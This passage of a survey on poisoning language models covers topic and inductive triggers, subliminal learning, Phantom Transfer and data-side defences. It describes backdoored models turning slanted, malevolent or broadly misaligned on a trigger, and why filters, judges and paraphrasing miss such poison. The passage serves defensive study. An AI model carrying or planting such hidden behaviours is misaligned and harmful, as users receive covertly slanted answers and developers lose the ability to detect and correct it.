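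Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias, but much of the advantage may come from better-written training answers. Virtual Prompt Injection, one of the topic attacks, used answers written by GPT-4, whereas the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself. The other topic attacks averaged between 0.21 and 0.29, not much above the word triggers. The most negative single result, 0.61, came from a model whose score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 0.46 to 0.21. Guessing would score 0.25 because each question has four options, so anyone who tested this model would have rejected it.

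No attack made the answers much more positive. The best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. The model was already favourable, and its perplexity was higher on the positive training answers than on the negative ones, which suggests that the positive answers were harder to learn.

Das and colleagues tested two defences, CROW and CleanGen, and both had drawbacks. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its representations change more smoothly from one layer to the next. It left much of the negative slant from Virtual Prompt Injection in place and substantially lowered MMLU scores. In some models with a positive backdoor, it overcorrected and made the answers more negative than those of the clean model. CleanGen replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. It removed most of the bias with little loss on MMLU, but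 running two models doubles the computation. The reference model was also the original Llama 2 from which the backdoored models had been made, and a user who had that clean copy could use it instead of the suspect model.

### The cost of a broad trigger

Users almost never type a rare trigger string by accident, but they do ask about a trigger topic in normal use. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day and one in 10,000 is about the attacker's topic, the backdoor could activate 100 times a day. An attacker who wants to sway public opinion needs that exposure, but each activation is also a chance for the developer to notice the backdoor.

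A developer can test for a slant without knowing that there is a backdoor, by asking the model about many well-known topics. Given 50 questions about abortion, the clean Alpaca would give about 5 negative answers and the poisoned one about 16, a difference that is hard to miss. Positive slants are harder to detect. Yan and colleagues raised the share of positive answers about Biden from 82.5% to 93.0%, or from about 41 answers in 50 to about 46. That difference could easily be chance, though the attacker also gains less from it.

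A backdoor with a broad trigger can also affect neighbouring inputs. Yan and colleagues trained a model to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to questions about Java. Their slants on political and company topics also had little effect on related topics. Das and colleagues did not measure spread to other topics, although it is a greater concern when most or all of the fine-tuning data is poisoned.

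*Hidden Killer* measured how much worse a common sentence structure performs as a trigger than a rare one. A structure found in only 0.01% of film reviews gave a success rate of 96.9% and an accuracy of 90.4% on clean reviews. One found in 32% of reviews gave a success rate of 88.9% and an accuracy of 86.6%. This drop in accuracy is smaller than one might expect, since a model that called every review with the common structure positive would misclassify about 16% of all reviews, assuming that half of them are negative. The model probably relied partly on quirks of the paraphrasing program, which would mean that the structure was not the whole trigger.

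Style triggers follow the same pattern. A classifier distinguished reviews rewritten in a biblical style from the originals 94.7% of the time, and that style also succeeded as a trigger 94.7% of the time. For rewrites in the style of tweets, the figures were 78.4% and 72.3%. In agents, a trigger can even be a situation that arises in normal work, a case discussed in the section on later training.

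### Triggers that the model infers

The attacker doesn't fully control which inputs a model will treat as the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. The trigger was a citation of a numbered section of a technical document, and the researchers expected the model to respond to any citation of that form. They tested 42 phrases and found that the backdoor generalised more narrowly than they had expected.

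*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) reports much broader generalisation. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the payload from what it already knows. The researchers fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals matching those of the protective robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's killer robot. A search of the fine-tuning data would find neither the trigger nor the payload, because the model connected them through its knowledge of the films.

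In one experiment, researchers wrote 90 harmless facts that fitted Hitler's biography, none of which could identify him on its own. They put these facts in a distinctive format, which served as the trigger, and mixed them with ordinary data. The fine-tuned model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned when a user asked for that format, but otherwise behaved normally. A reviewer would have had no reason to remove any of the facts for its content, though the shared format might have stood out.

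An attacker who relies on inference can use only associations that the model already has, and can't be sure how widely they will affect its behaviour. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, it also answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention. A user who asked about recent inventions would easily notice that side effect.

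## Hidden preferences carried by harmless-looking text

In subliminal learning, first described by Cloud, Le and colleagues in July 2025, one language model passes a trait, such as a fondness for owls, to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Someone who read the 90 individually harmless facts about Hitler together could have worked out whom they described, but a reader could not work out the trait from this text.

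### Learning a favourite animal from lists of numbers

In the main experiment, a teacher model receives a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling it that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and use the rest to fine-tune a student model, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction. After training, the student names the teacher's favourite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

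In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and 10,000 number lists per teacher. They asked each student for its favourite animal with 50 phrasings, 100 times each. When the lists came from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

The effect largely depends on the student and teacher being the same model. It disappeared when researchers used the same data to train a student based on Qwen2.5 instead of the teacher's own model, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Even closely related models that started from different checkpoints did not always pass on the trait.

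### Why the student follows the teacher

Gradient matching requires a long search for text whose gradient points the same way as the target's. If the teacher and student models start from the same weights, the text the teacher generates has roughly this property without any search.

Suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step $\Delta$, which follows the gradient of a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$ downhill. Now give both models an unrelated input, and for simplicity let the output be a single number $f$. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\nabla f \cdot \Delta$. Training the student to close that gap, with the squared difference as the loss, moves its weights by

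$$s = \eta\,(\nabla f \cdot \Delta)\,\nabla f \qquad \text{so that} \qquad s \cdot \Delta = \eta\,(\nabla f \cdot \Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's, and a small enough step can't raise the trait loss. For example, let $\Delta = (3, -1)$ in some small unit and $\nabla f = (-1, 1)$. The teacher's output falls by 4, and copying it moves the student in the direction $(4, -4)$. The dot product with $\Delta$ is $12 + 4 = 16$, which is $(-4)^2$.

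This works for any input, including a list of numbers. It requires shared weights because the same $\nabla f$ determines both how the teacher's output changed and how the student's weights change. If the student has different weights, the two gradients differ, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

The argument covers only one small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a full training run. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that were not used in its training. They then trained a student with the same starting weights only to copy the three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on digits, it classified an average of 55.3% of test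 digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

The cosine between the student's gradient and the trait's gradient averaged less than 0.01, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards the trait, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before. A published defence that keeps the student close to its starting point early in training reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

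Language models learn less efficiently this way because the student sees only the tokens the teacher sampled, not its exact outputs. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations have needed tens of thousands of examples.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained and used. Nief and colleagues had fine-tuned the wolf-loving student with Qwen's default system prompt. Without that prompt, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. The effect peaked with medium-sized LoRA adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. But *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a later reply, reports that the trait transferred at every adapter size and in full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate for each adapter size and enough data, up to a million examples. Training on 25,800 different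 examples twice was more effective than training on 10,000 examples 40 times.

An attacker would therefore need a copy of the victim's model and a great deal of data to use subliminal learning. The victim would also have to fine-tune on something like lists of numbers.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026, since revised) removed most of these restrictions. In its scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on ordinary instructions so that it gives shorter answers. The attacker wants the model to favour a certain person, country or religion as well.

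A teacher model that favours the target gives brief answers to everyday prompts, and filters then remove every answer that appears to refer to the target. The remaining examples look like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, the pro-British dataset includes a prompt to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the answer "59°".

Draganov and colleagues used the 52,000 prompts behind Alpaca and tested four targets. They asked each student 50 variants of a question about its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. The table gives the share of answers that named the target when the teacher was Gemma 3, Google's open model:

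| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Ronald Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

Students trained on short answers from a teacher without a preference named the targets at most 2% of the time.

When Gemma 3 was the teacher, only the Gemma 3 student shared its starting weights, yet that student averaged 52%, slightly below GPT-4.1's 56%. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the GPT-4.1 student averaged 70% and the other three between 14% and 35%. Shared starting weights may therefore help, but the attack works without them. Text from GPT-4.1 did not make any student favour Stalin, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 had refused to play an admirer of Stalin.

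The attack's success is hard to predict for a new target. In a test with a smaller dataset, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. When the researchers tried to promote 30 public figures in the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of answers naming the figure rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong and by at least 10 for ten others, but did not rise for Picasso or Orwell. The attack can also change what a model says about itself. Llama 3.1 said it was conscious in 56% of tests after poisoned training, compared with 16% after clean training.

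A version with a trigger made students favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of that dataset was clean. The trigger was not very precise, since prompts that mentioned the United States also increased the preference. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much worse.

The poison also lowered test scores, which a developer might notice. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma 3's clean answers and between 23% and 36% after training on its poisoned ones. With answers from GPT-4.1, the drop was smaller, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. A developer without a clean version of the same dataset might blame the drop on the short answers.

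### How the poison got past defences on the data

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the training data before fine-tuning. One, removing 10% of the examples at random, was a control. Word-frequency filters removed examples containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. Language-model judges read the examples and flagged suspicious ones. The filters and judges each came in an ordinary version and an informed one. The informed judge received a description of the attack and its target, and the informed filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. In the paraphrasing defence, a language model reworded every answer.

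None of the filters or judges flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The ordinary judge flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset. Even the examples that the informed judge flagged contained little evidence of poisoning. In the pro-British data, for instance, it flagged "Tea. Rain." given as two examples of a liquid.

The filters and judges can detect other kinds of poisoned data. Both ordinary versions caught every example of a standard backdoor with a fixed trigger word, and both informed versions caught the whole set of Hitler facts. But when the researchers made the poison for this attack, they used a similar judge, built on the same language model, to remove suspicious answers. The informed judge was therefore repeating a check that the data had already passed, which partly explains its low detection rate. A judge based on a different or stronger model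 might find more.

The next table averages the share of answers that named the target over 16 runs, one for each combination of student and target, with Gemma 3 as the teacher:

| Defence | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, ordinary | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, informed | 52.8% |
| Judge, ordinary | 53.3% |
| Judge, informed | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 35.9% |

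The filters and judges could not have done much better. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so removing 6% of them left the other 94% in the data.

Paraphrasing was the most effective defence. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the preference for Reagan from 78% in the control to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, which seems too dismissive given that drop and an average reduction of 20 percentage points. But paraphrasing was not reliable, since the same model's preference for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Single results are also noisy. OLMo 2 named Stalin 2% of the time with no defence and 35% after randomly removing a tenth of the data, which should have made almost no difference.

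The researchers tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four look for examples with unusual representations, and after each of them the student still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison for all four targets, which no real defender would have. It stopped the attack for Stalin, the target whose poison it recognised best, cutting the rate from 65% to zero. The rates for the other three targets were still between 34% and 56%. Overall, the classifier identified the right one of five datasets about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that the text contains a detectable pattern, but that the pattern is faint in any single answer.

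Human reviewers might notice something that the software missed. Draganov and colleagues thought the samples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether reviewers could find a pattern. Short answers leave little room for clues, and the researchers have not shown that the attack stays hidden in longer answers.

### Why the share of poison matters here

In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor however much clean text surrounded them. When Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on data containing pro-Catholic examples, the effect depended instead on the share of poisoned examples. With that share held at 40%, a dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

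This could be because clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, whereas Phantom Transfer's main version has no trigger. Its signal seems to lie in small word choices that occur in all kinds of answers, and clean answers teach the model to make those choices neutrally.

A toy model with one weight $w$ shows the effect. Let $w = 1$ mean a full preference and $w = 0$ none, and let $p$ be the share of poisoned examples. If poisoned examples pull $w$ towards 1 and clean ones pull it towards 0, the average loss is

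$$L(w) = p\,(1-w)^2 + (1-p)\,w^2$$

which is lowest at $w = p$. With 40% poison the model settles at 0.4, whether the dataset has 5,000 examples or 5 million. With a rare trigger, clean examples have no effect on $w$, so the second term disappears and the lowest point is $w = 1$ for any $p$ above zero. What matters then is whether the model takes enough training steps on the poison to get there, which depends on the number of poisoned examples.

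Another result fits this explanation. Poisoned answers to open-ended prompts had more effect when the rest of the dataset was poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as sums, than when the rest was clean. The clean examples may have counteracted the poisoning, although the narrow answers may also have carried some of the preference.

The lack of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, because Graf and colleagues' comments in favour of one company had no trigger either, yet their effect seemed to depend on the amount of poison. Those comments named the company, and most web pages never mention it or its rival, so clean text did little to counteract them. The important difference may be whether the model learns anything from the clean data about the behaviour the attacker wants to change.

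The training stage is a weaker explanation. Pretraining is much longer than fine-tuning and starts from an untrained model, but the near-constant number of poisoned examples also held in fine-tuning, where the amount of clean data varied by a factor of 100. The evidence from Draganov and colleagues is much narrower, because they compared datasets that differed in size by a factor of two, with one target and one student model. Repeating their comparison with a rare trigger would show whether the payload explains the difference.

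If the share does matter, a developer can weaken the attack by adding clean data, provided they have enough data they can trust.

### Competing explanations of hidden transfer

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute the result of the number-list experiment to a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its representations. They computed this vector as the average shift that the instruction to love an animal causes in the teacher's representations, and found that training shifts the student's representations in nearly the same direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a teacher without the instruction caused transfer.

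The steering vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues computed one for each of 16 animals. Four of the vectors had no effect on Qwen's stated favourite when added directly, and students did not pick up a preference for those four animals from numbers either. But the vector does not fully explain the transfer, because undoing the change along the student's own vector removed only a little over half of the preference.

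They argue that some of a steering vector's effects relate to its meaning, while others are quirks of the particular model. Filtering removes the first kind from the number lists, but the remaining quirks are enough to teach the student the whole vector. Another model has different quirks, so it learns nothing useful from the lists. In their tests, OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

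Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation that allows transfer between models. Their hypothesis, known as log-linearity, is that the probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $x$ under a system prompt $s$ approximately follows

$$\log p(r \mid s, x) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(x, r)$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn text into vectors with roughly 10,000 entries. A trait is then a direction $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, the difference between having the instruction and having none. Almost any example has a small positive or negative dot product with $v$, even if it has nothing to do with the trait. A dataset in which most of these products are positive moves the model towards the trait.

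Small effects that all point the same way can add up to more than larger random ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each example pushes the model 0.01 units towards owls and one unit in a random direction. After $n$ examples, the pushes towards owls total $0.01n$, while the random ones partly cancel, so their total grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. At 10,000 examples, both totals are 100. At 40,000, the push towards owls is 400 and the random part is 200.

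Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea by filtering an ordinary preference dataset, without writing any new text. They kept only the pairs of answers whose ranking would agree most with a hidden instruction. Models trained on these pairs learned the instructed behaviour, such as answering in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The effect carried over to other model families. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, attribute this to $\psi$ being roughly the same in different models.

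That assumption can't hold for all text, or number lists would work across model families too. Adapter size also affects the two methods differently. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, larger LoRA adapters picked up a trait more strongly from selected preference pairs but needed more data to learn it from numbers. The same mathematics may describe both methods, but they probably work somewhat differently.

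Draganov and colleagues suggest that Phantom Transfer works because models learn similar associations in pretraining between the targets and subtle patterns of wording. This would explain why the preference crosses model families and partly survives paraphrasing. It also fits the effect of prompt type, since a teacher model can vary its wording more in a story than in a definition. Training on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts made Gemma 3 name Catholicism more than 50% of the time, while the rate stayed below 20% with the same number of answers to less open prompts.

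The researchers also tried to reproduce the attack with steering vectors, and did not filter the results. Some of the answers were openly religious, including one that called a visit to the zoo a chance to admire God's creation. Students still named the target or something closely related at most 26% of the time, much less than with the filtered text from an instructed teacher. The researchers found this confusing, and acknowledge that a different way of building the vectors might work better.

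Phantom Transfer may therefore not be subliminal learning. A commenter on an earlier post, *Subliminal learning across models*, suggested reserving "subliminal learning" for effects that stay within one model and calling the rest "subtle generalization". A defender who rewrites the data with an unrelated model should remove the signal in number lists if it is a quirk of one model, but may preserve the associations behind Phantom Transfer if most models share them. Draganov and colleagues have not yet identified which features of the text carry the preference.

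## What inspection of the data can and cannot find

A filter can only remove poison that differs from clean text in some way the filter measures. Data teams have several such tools, and each misses poison that lacks the property it relies on:

| Tool | What it relies on | Poison it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | The same text appears many times | One comment repeated on otherwise different pages |
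| Quality classifier | The document is badly written | A planted comment on a well-written page |
| Perplexity filter | The text is garbled | Fluent answers with a slant |
| Word-frequency test | Some words are unusually common | Preferences carried by ordinary words |
| Model judge | A reader could see what is wrong | Answers that are acceptable one by one |
| Tracing a behaviour to its examples | Someone has already seen the behaviour | Backdoors that nobody has triggered |

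A quality classifier rejected the gibberish in *Winter Soldier*, but the short answers that Draganov and colleagues used in Phantom Transfer got past word-frequency tests and model judges. Deduplication may not stop an attacker who posts the same comment on thousands of pages. When Graf and colleagues added it to their pipeline, just as many planted comments survived. The program compared whole documents, so two pages with the same comment probably still counted as different documents.

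A data team can also filter text by its origin. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive snapshots of a page to find text added later. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* likewise suggests giving anonymous web text less weight, but says that nobody can guarantee clean data. These measures work even if the poison looks innocent, but they would discard a lot of honest writing, and Graf and colleagues did not test the ones they suggest.

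### Rare poison and false alarms

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so the poisoned share of everything it flags is

$$\frac{225}{225 + 0.01 \times 99{,}999{,}750} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}400}$$

At a minute each, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read all the documents, and might still not recognise the poison.

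The developer could instead delete all the flagged documents without reading them. This would remove 1% of the corpus, much less than quality filters already discard. It would leave 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and in the largest pretraining experiments even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor. The filter would therefore have stopped this attack, but an attacker who planted 2,500 documents would still have had 250 left, enough to succeed.

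Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a similar calculation for a corpus of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. An attacker would have to plant 287 million poisoned tokens, only 0.00029% of the corpus, so they conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let enough poison through. The percentage makes the attack look easier than it is. At their figure of 1,150 tokens per document, the attacker needs about 250,000 documents in the corpus, instead of the 250 needed without a filter, and most of the web pages an attacker tries never enter it. On the other hand, they assume that the filter never flags clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

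Both calculations also assume that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document. Documents from one attack tend to resemble each other, so a filter that catches 90% of poison on average may catch nearly all of one attack and nearly none of another. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test in advance whether it catches their documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that developers keep their filters secret. They also suggest planting known bad samples from time to time to check that nobody has tampered with the filters.

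### Patterns that no single example contains

When hundreds of otherwise sound answers recommend the same kettle, a judge that reads one answer at a time will pass them all, because the poisoning is evident only from how many answers make the recommendation.

The effect of an example can also depend on what else is in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with a certain first name, the trigger. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained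 the trigger name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

They found the same pattern in three settings that don't involve subliminal learning:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | Poison mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as if in the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
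| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads a handwritten digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so training could link German to either. It favours the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input and a smaller change to the weights is enough. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the German never appears. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves only the name to explain it. In the model, the share of the trait that the student shows is

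$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, with $c$ much larger. For $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% is not evidence for the model.

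A company might test a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it and looking for odd behaviour. In the German experiment, that test would have found nothing. The result also limits the advice to dilute suspicious data. Clean data seems to weaken Phantom Transfer's main attack, which has no trigger, but here the model learns to respond to the trigger from similar clean data. Unrelated clean data is safer. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German disappeared.

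Removing the names from all the prompts also eliminated the effect in all nine settings the researchers tried. They suggest that developers remove or standardise features that identify a dataset's source before mixing it with others, but they have not tested this as a defence. Their language experiments used only two small models. Large enough amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data.

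### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

A program that counted names would flag the Brindlewick, but it would also flag every product that customers really do recommend. Suppose all 50 buyers of a small company's kettle like it and post glowing reviews. A classifier trained on those reviews learns to associate the kettle's name with a positive review. A clean-label attacker who invents 50 glowing reviews of the Brindlewick produces the same kind of data, and the classifier learns the same association. The two cases differ in who wrote the reviews and why, which the text doesn't record.

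In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a backdoor trigger in image data can look like a natural feature of the data. They pasted hats onto training photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Hats also occur in real photographs, so a detector that flagged the altered pictures would have to flag ordinary hats too. Some features work as triggers without any attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also found patterns that act like backdoor triggers in image classifiers trained only on clean data.

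Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must assume something about the attack or the clean data, and fails when the assumption is false. Some detectors assume that the trigger is small, so they fail on a larger one such as a hat. Others assume latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the model's representations. The defence Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label poison can break that assumption, because a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat still helps a model recognise cats.

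Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average score on examples with a certain feature when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Pictures of a rare dog breed have high strength because a few of them greatly improve recognition of the breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes almost nothing. A successful backdoor takes $g$ from low to high with a small number of poisoned examples, so its strength must be high at some point in that range. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger.

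The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight versions of dirty-label and clean-label attacks. They estimated the strength of features by training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data, then removed the 10% of examples (20% in one case) that their method ranked as most suspicious. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six of the eight cases, but in one clean-label case it reached only 71.3% on images with the trigger, compared with 84.7% for the new method.

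The new assumption also failed once. When 5% of the images were poisoned, random halves of the data already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets solved the problem, but the researchers found the problem by checking their scores against the known list of poisoned images, which a real defender doesn't have.

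Nobody could train 100,000 language models to check a corpus. Text also contains many rare, strong features that a developer wants to keep. For example, a model may learn about a small town from a handful of pages, and a method that removes the strongest features could delete those pages first.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) describes a defence against image attacks that have a single target and no trigger. It also relies on an assumption about what an attack needs to succeed, namely that poison that makes a network confuse a dog with a cat must make some pictures labelled "cat" resemble dogs inside the network. The defence therefore compares the network's internal statistics for each picture with the average for every class, and discards pictures that lie closer to a class other than their own. It detected poison made by feature collision and gradient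 matching, and the poisoned pictures it missed generally didn't affect the trained network. It needs a well-trained network to compute the statistics, and free text has no classes to compare.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

With language models, a defender can often make an assumption about the payload. There are many innocent reasons for a model to favour a product, but few for it to run a program from an unknown source. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that searching for the data behind a specific dangerous behaviour may be easier than searching for poison in general, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours to check.

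Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, search in this way using the same dot product as gradient matching. They collect examples of the bad behaviour, compute their gradients, and score each training example by how closely its gradient aligns with theirs. Computing full gradients for a large dataset would take too long, so they use only gradients from the last four blocks of the network and compress the result. On eight GPUs, they processed a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples in about an hour.

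They first tested the method on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code, using the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions as the target. An insecure example outscored a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores are far too weak to find rare poison. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the secure examples would catch about 22% of the insecure ones in Mistral and 2.5% in Qwen.

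The method is more useful when a developer can discard a lot of data. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of the large dataset whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of a standard jailbreak attack on the resulting models by up to 22%, a larger reduction than filtering with a model judge achieved. Nobody had planted the removed examples, and many were harmless-looking records of failed tool calls or arithmetic word problems. The gradients therefore seem to contain information that a reader of the text would miss.

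*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested tracing on an actual backdoor. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 5% contained a trigger and an answer with altered sentiment. A method based on gradients with respect to the model's representations started from a prompt that had activated the backdoor and identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients with respect to the weights did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar. In both papers, the search starts from bad behaviour that someone has already observed. For a backdoor, this requires an input that activates it, and finding one is usually the hardest part.

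### Rewriting the data

A developer can also treat all the data as suspect and have a language model rewrite it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) do this before fine-tuning. For each training example, their program retrieves the most similar examples from a trusted dataset. It gives these and the original to the rewriting model, with an instruction to make the text safe. They then fine-tune the victim model only on the rewritten versions.

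They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The payload was compliance with harmful requests, and the average attack success rates were:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| CROW | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | 49.0% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Safety rewriting without trusted examples | 40.2% |
| Safety rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% |

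Rewriting with trusted examples increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen took 33.7 minutes. In a separate test on a clean dataset, rewriting did not lower average scores on seven benchmarks. The trusted examples mattered more against poison without a trigger. When 2% of the data taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests, its compliance rate rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. Plain paraphrasing left the rate at 73.3%, and rewriting with trusted examples reduced it to 33.4%, still far above the original rate.

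Halloran and Bhatt also prove that rewriting with trusted examples is more likely to produce benign output than rewriting without them. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the rewritten data is safe enough. Their payload was also openly harmful text, which a rewriting model has some chance of recognising.

Some developers already rewrite pretraining data to improve its quality, and Graf and colleagues tested how much planted text survives this. They had a language model rephrase documents in the style of Wikipedia, without telling it to look for anything harmful. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, but false or slanted claims about a company survived in 65.3%, which isn't surprising because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to keep a text's claims. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful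 answer, the trigger survived 6.7% of the time and the harmful content 70.0%. Rewriting would therefore break most of these backdoors but leave much of the harmful text in the corpus without a trigger.

Paraphrasing the data gave mixed results against Phantom Transfer, an attack that doesn't rely on odd strings or explicit claims. The developer also has to trust the model that does the paraphrasing. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its own hidden behaviour through the data it writes.

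### Voting among separately trained models

Partition voting limits the damage that a given number of poisoned examples can do, whatever they contain. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on each input. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding an example can't move any of the others. One added example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

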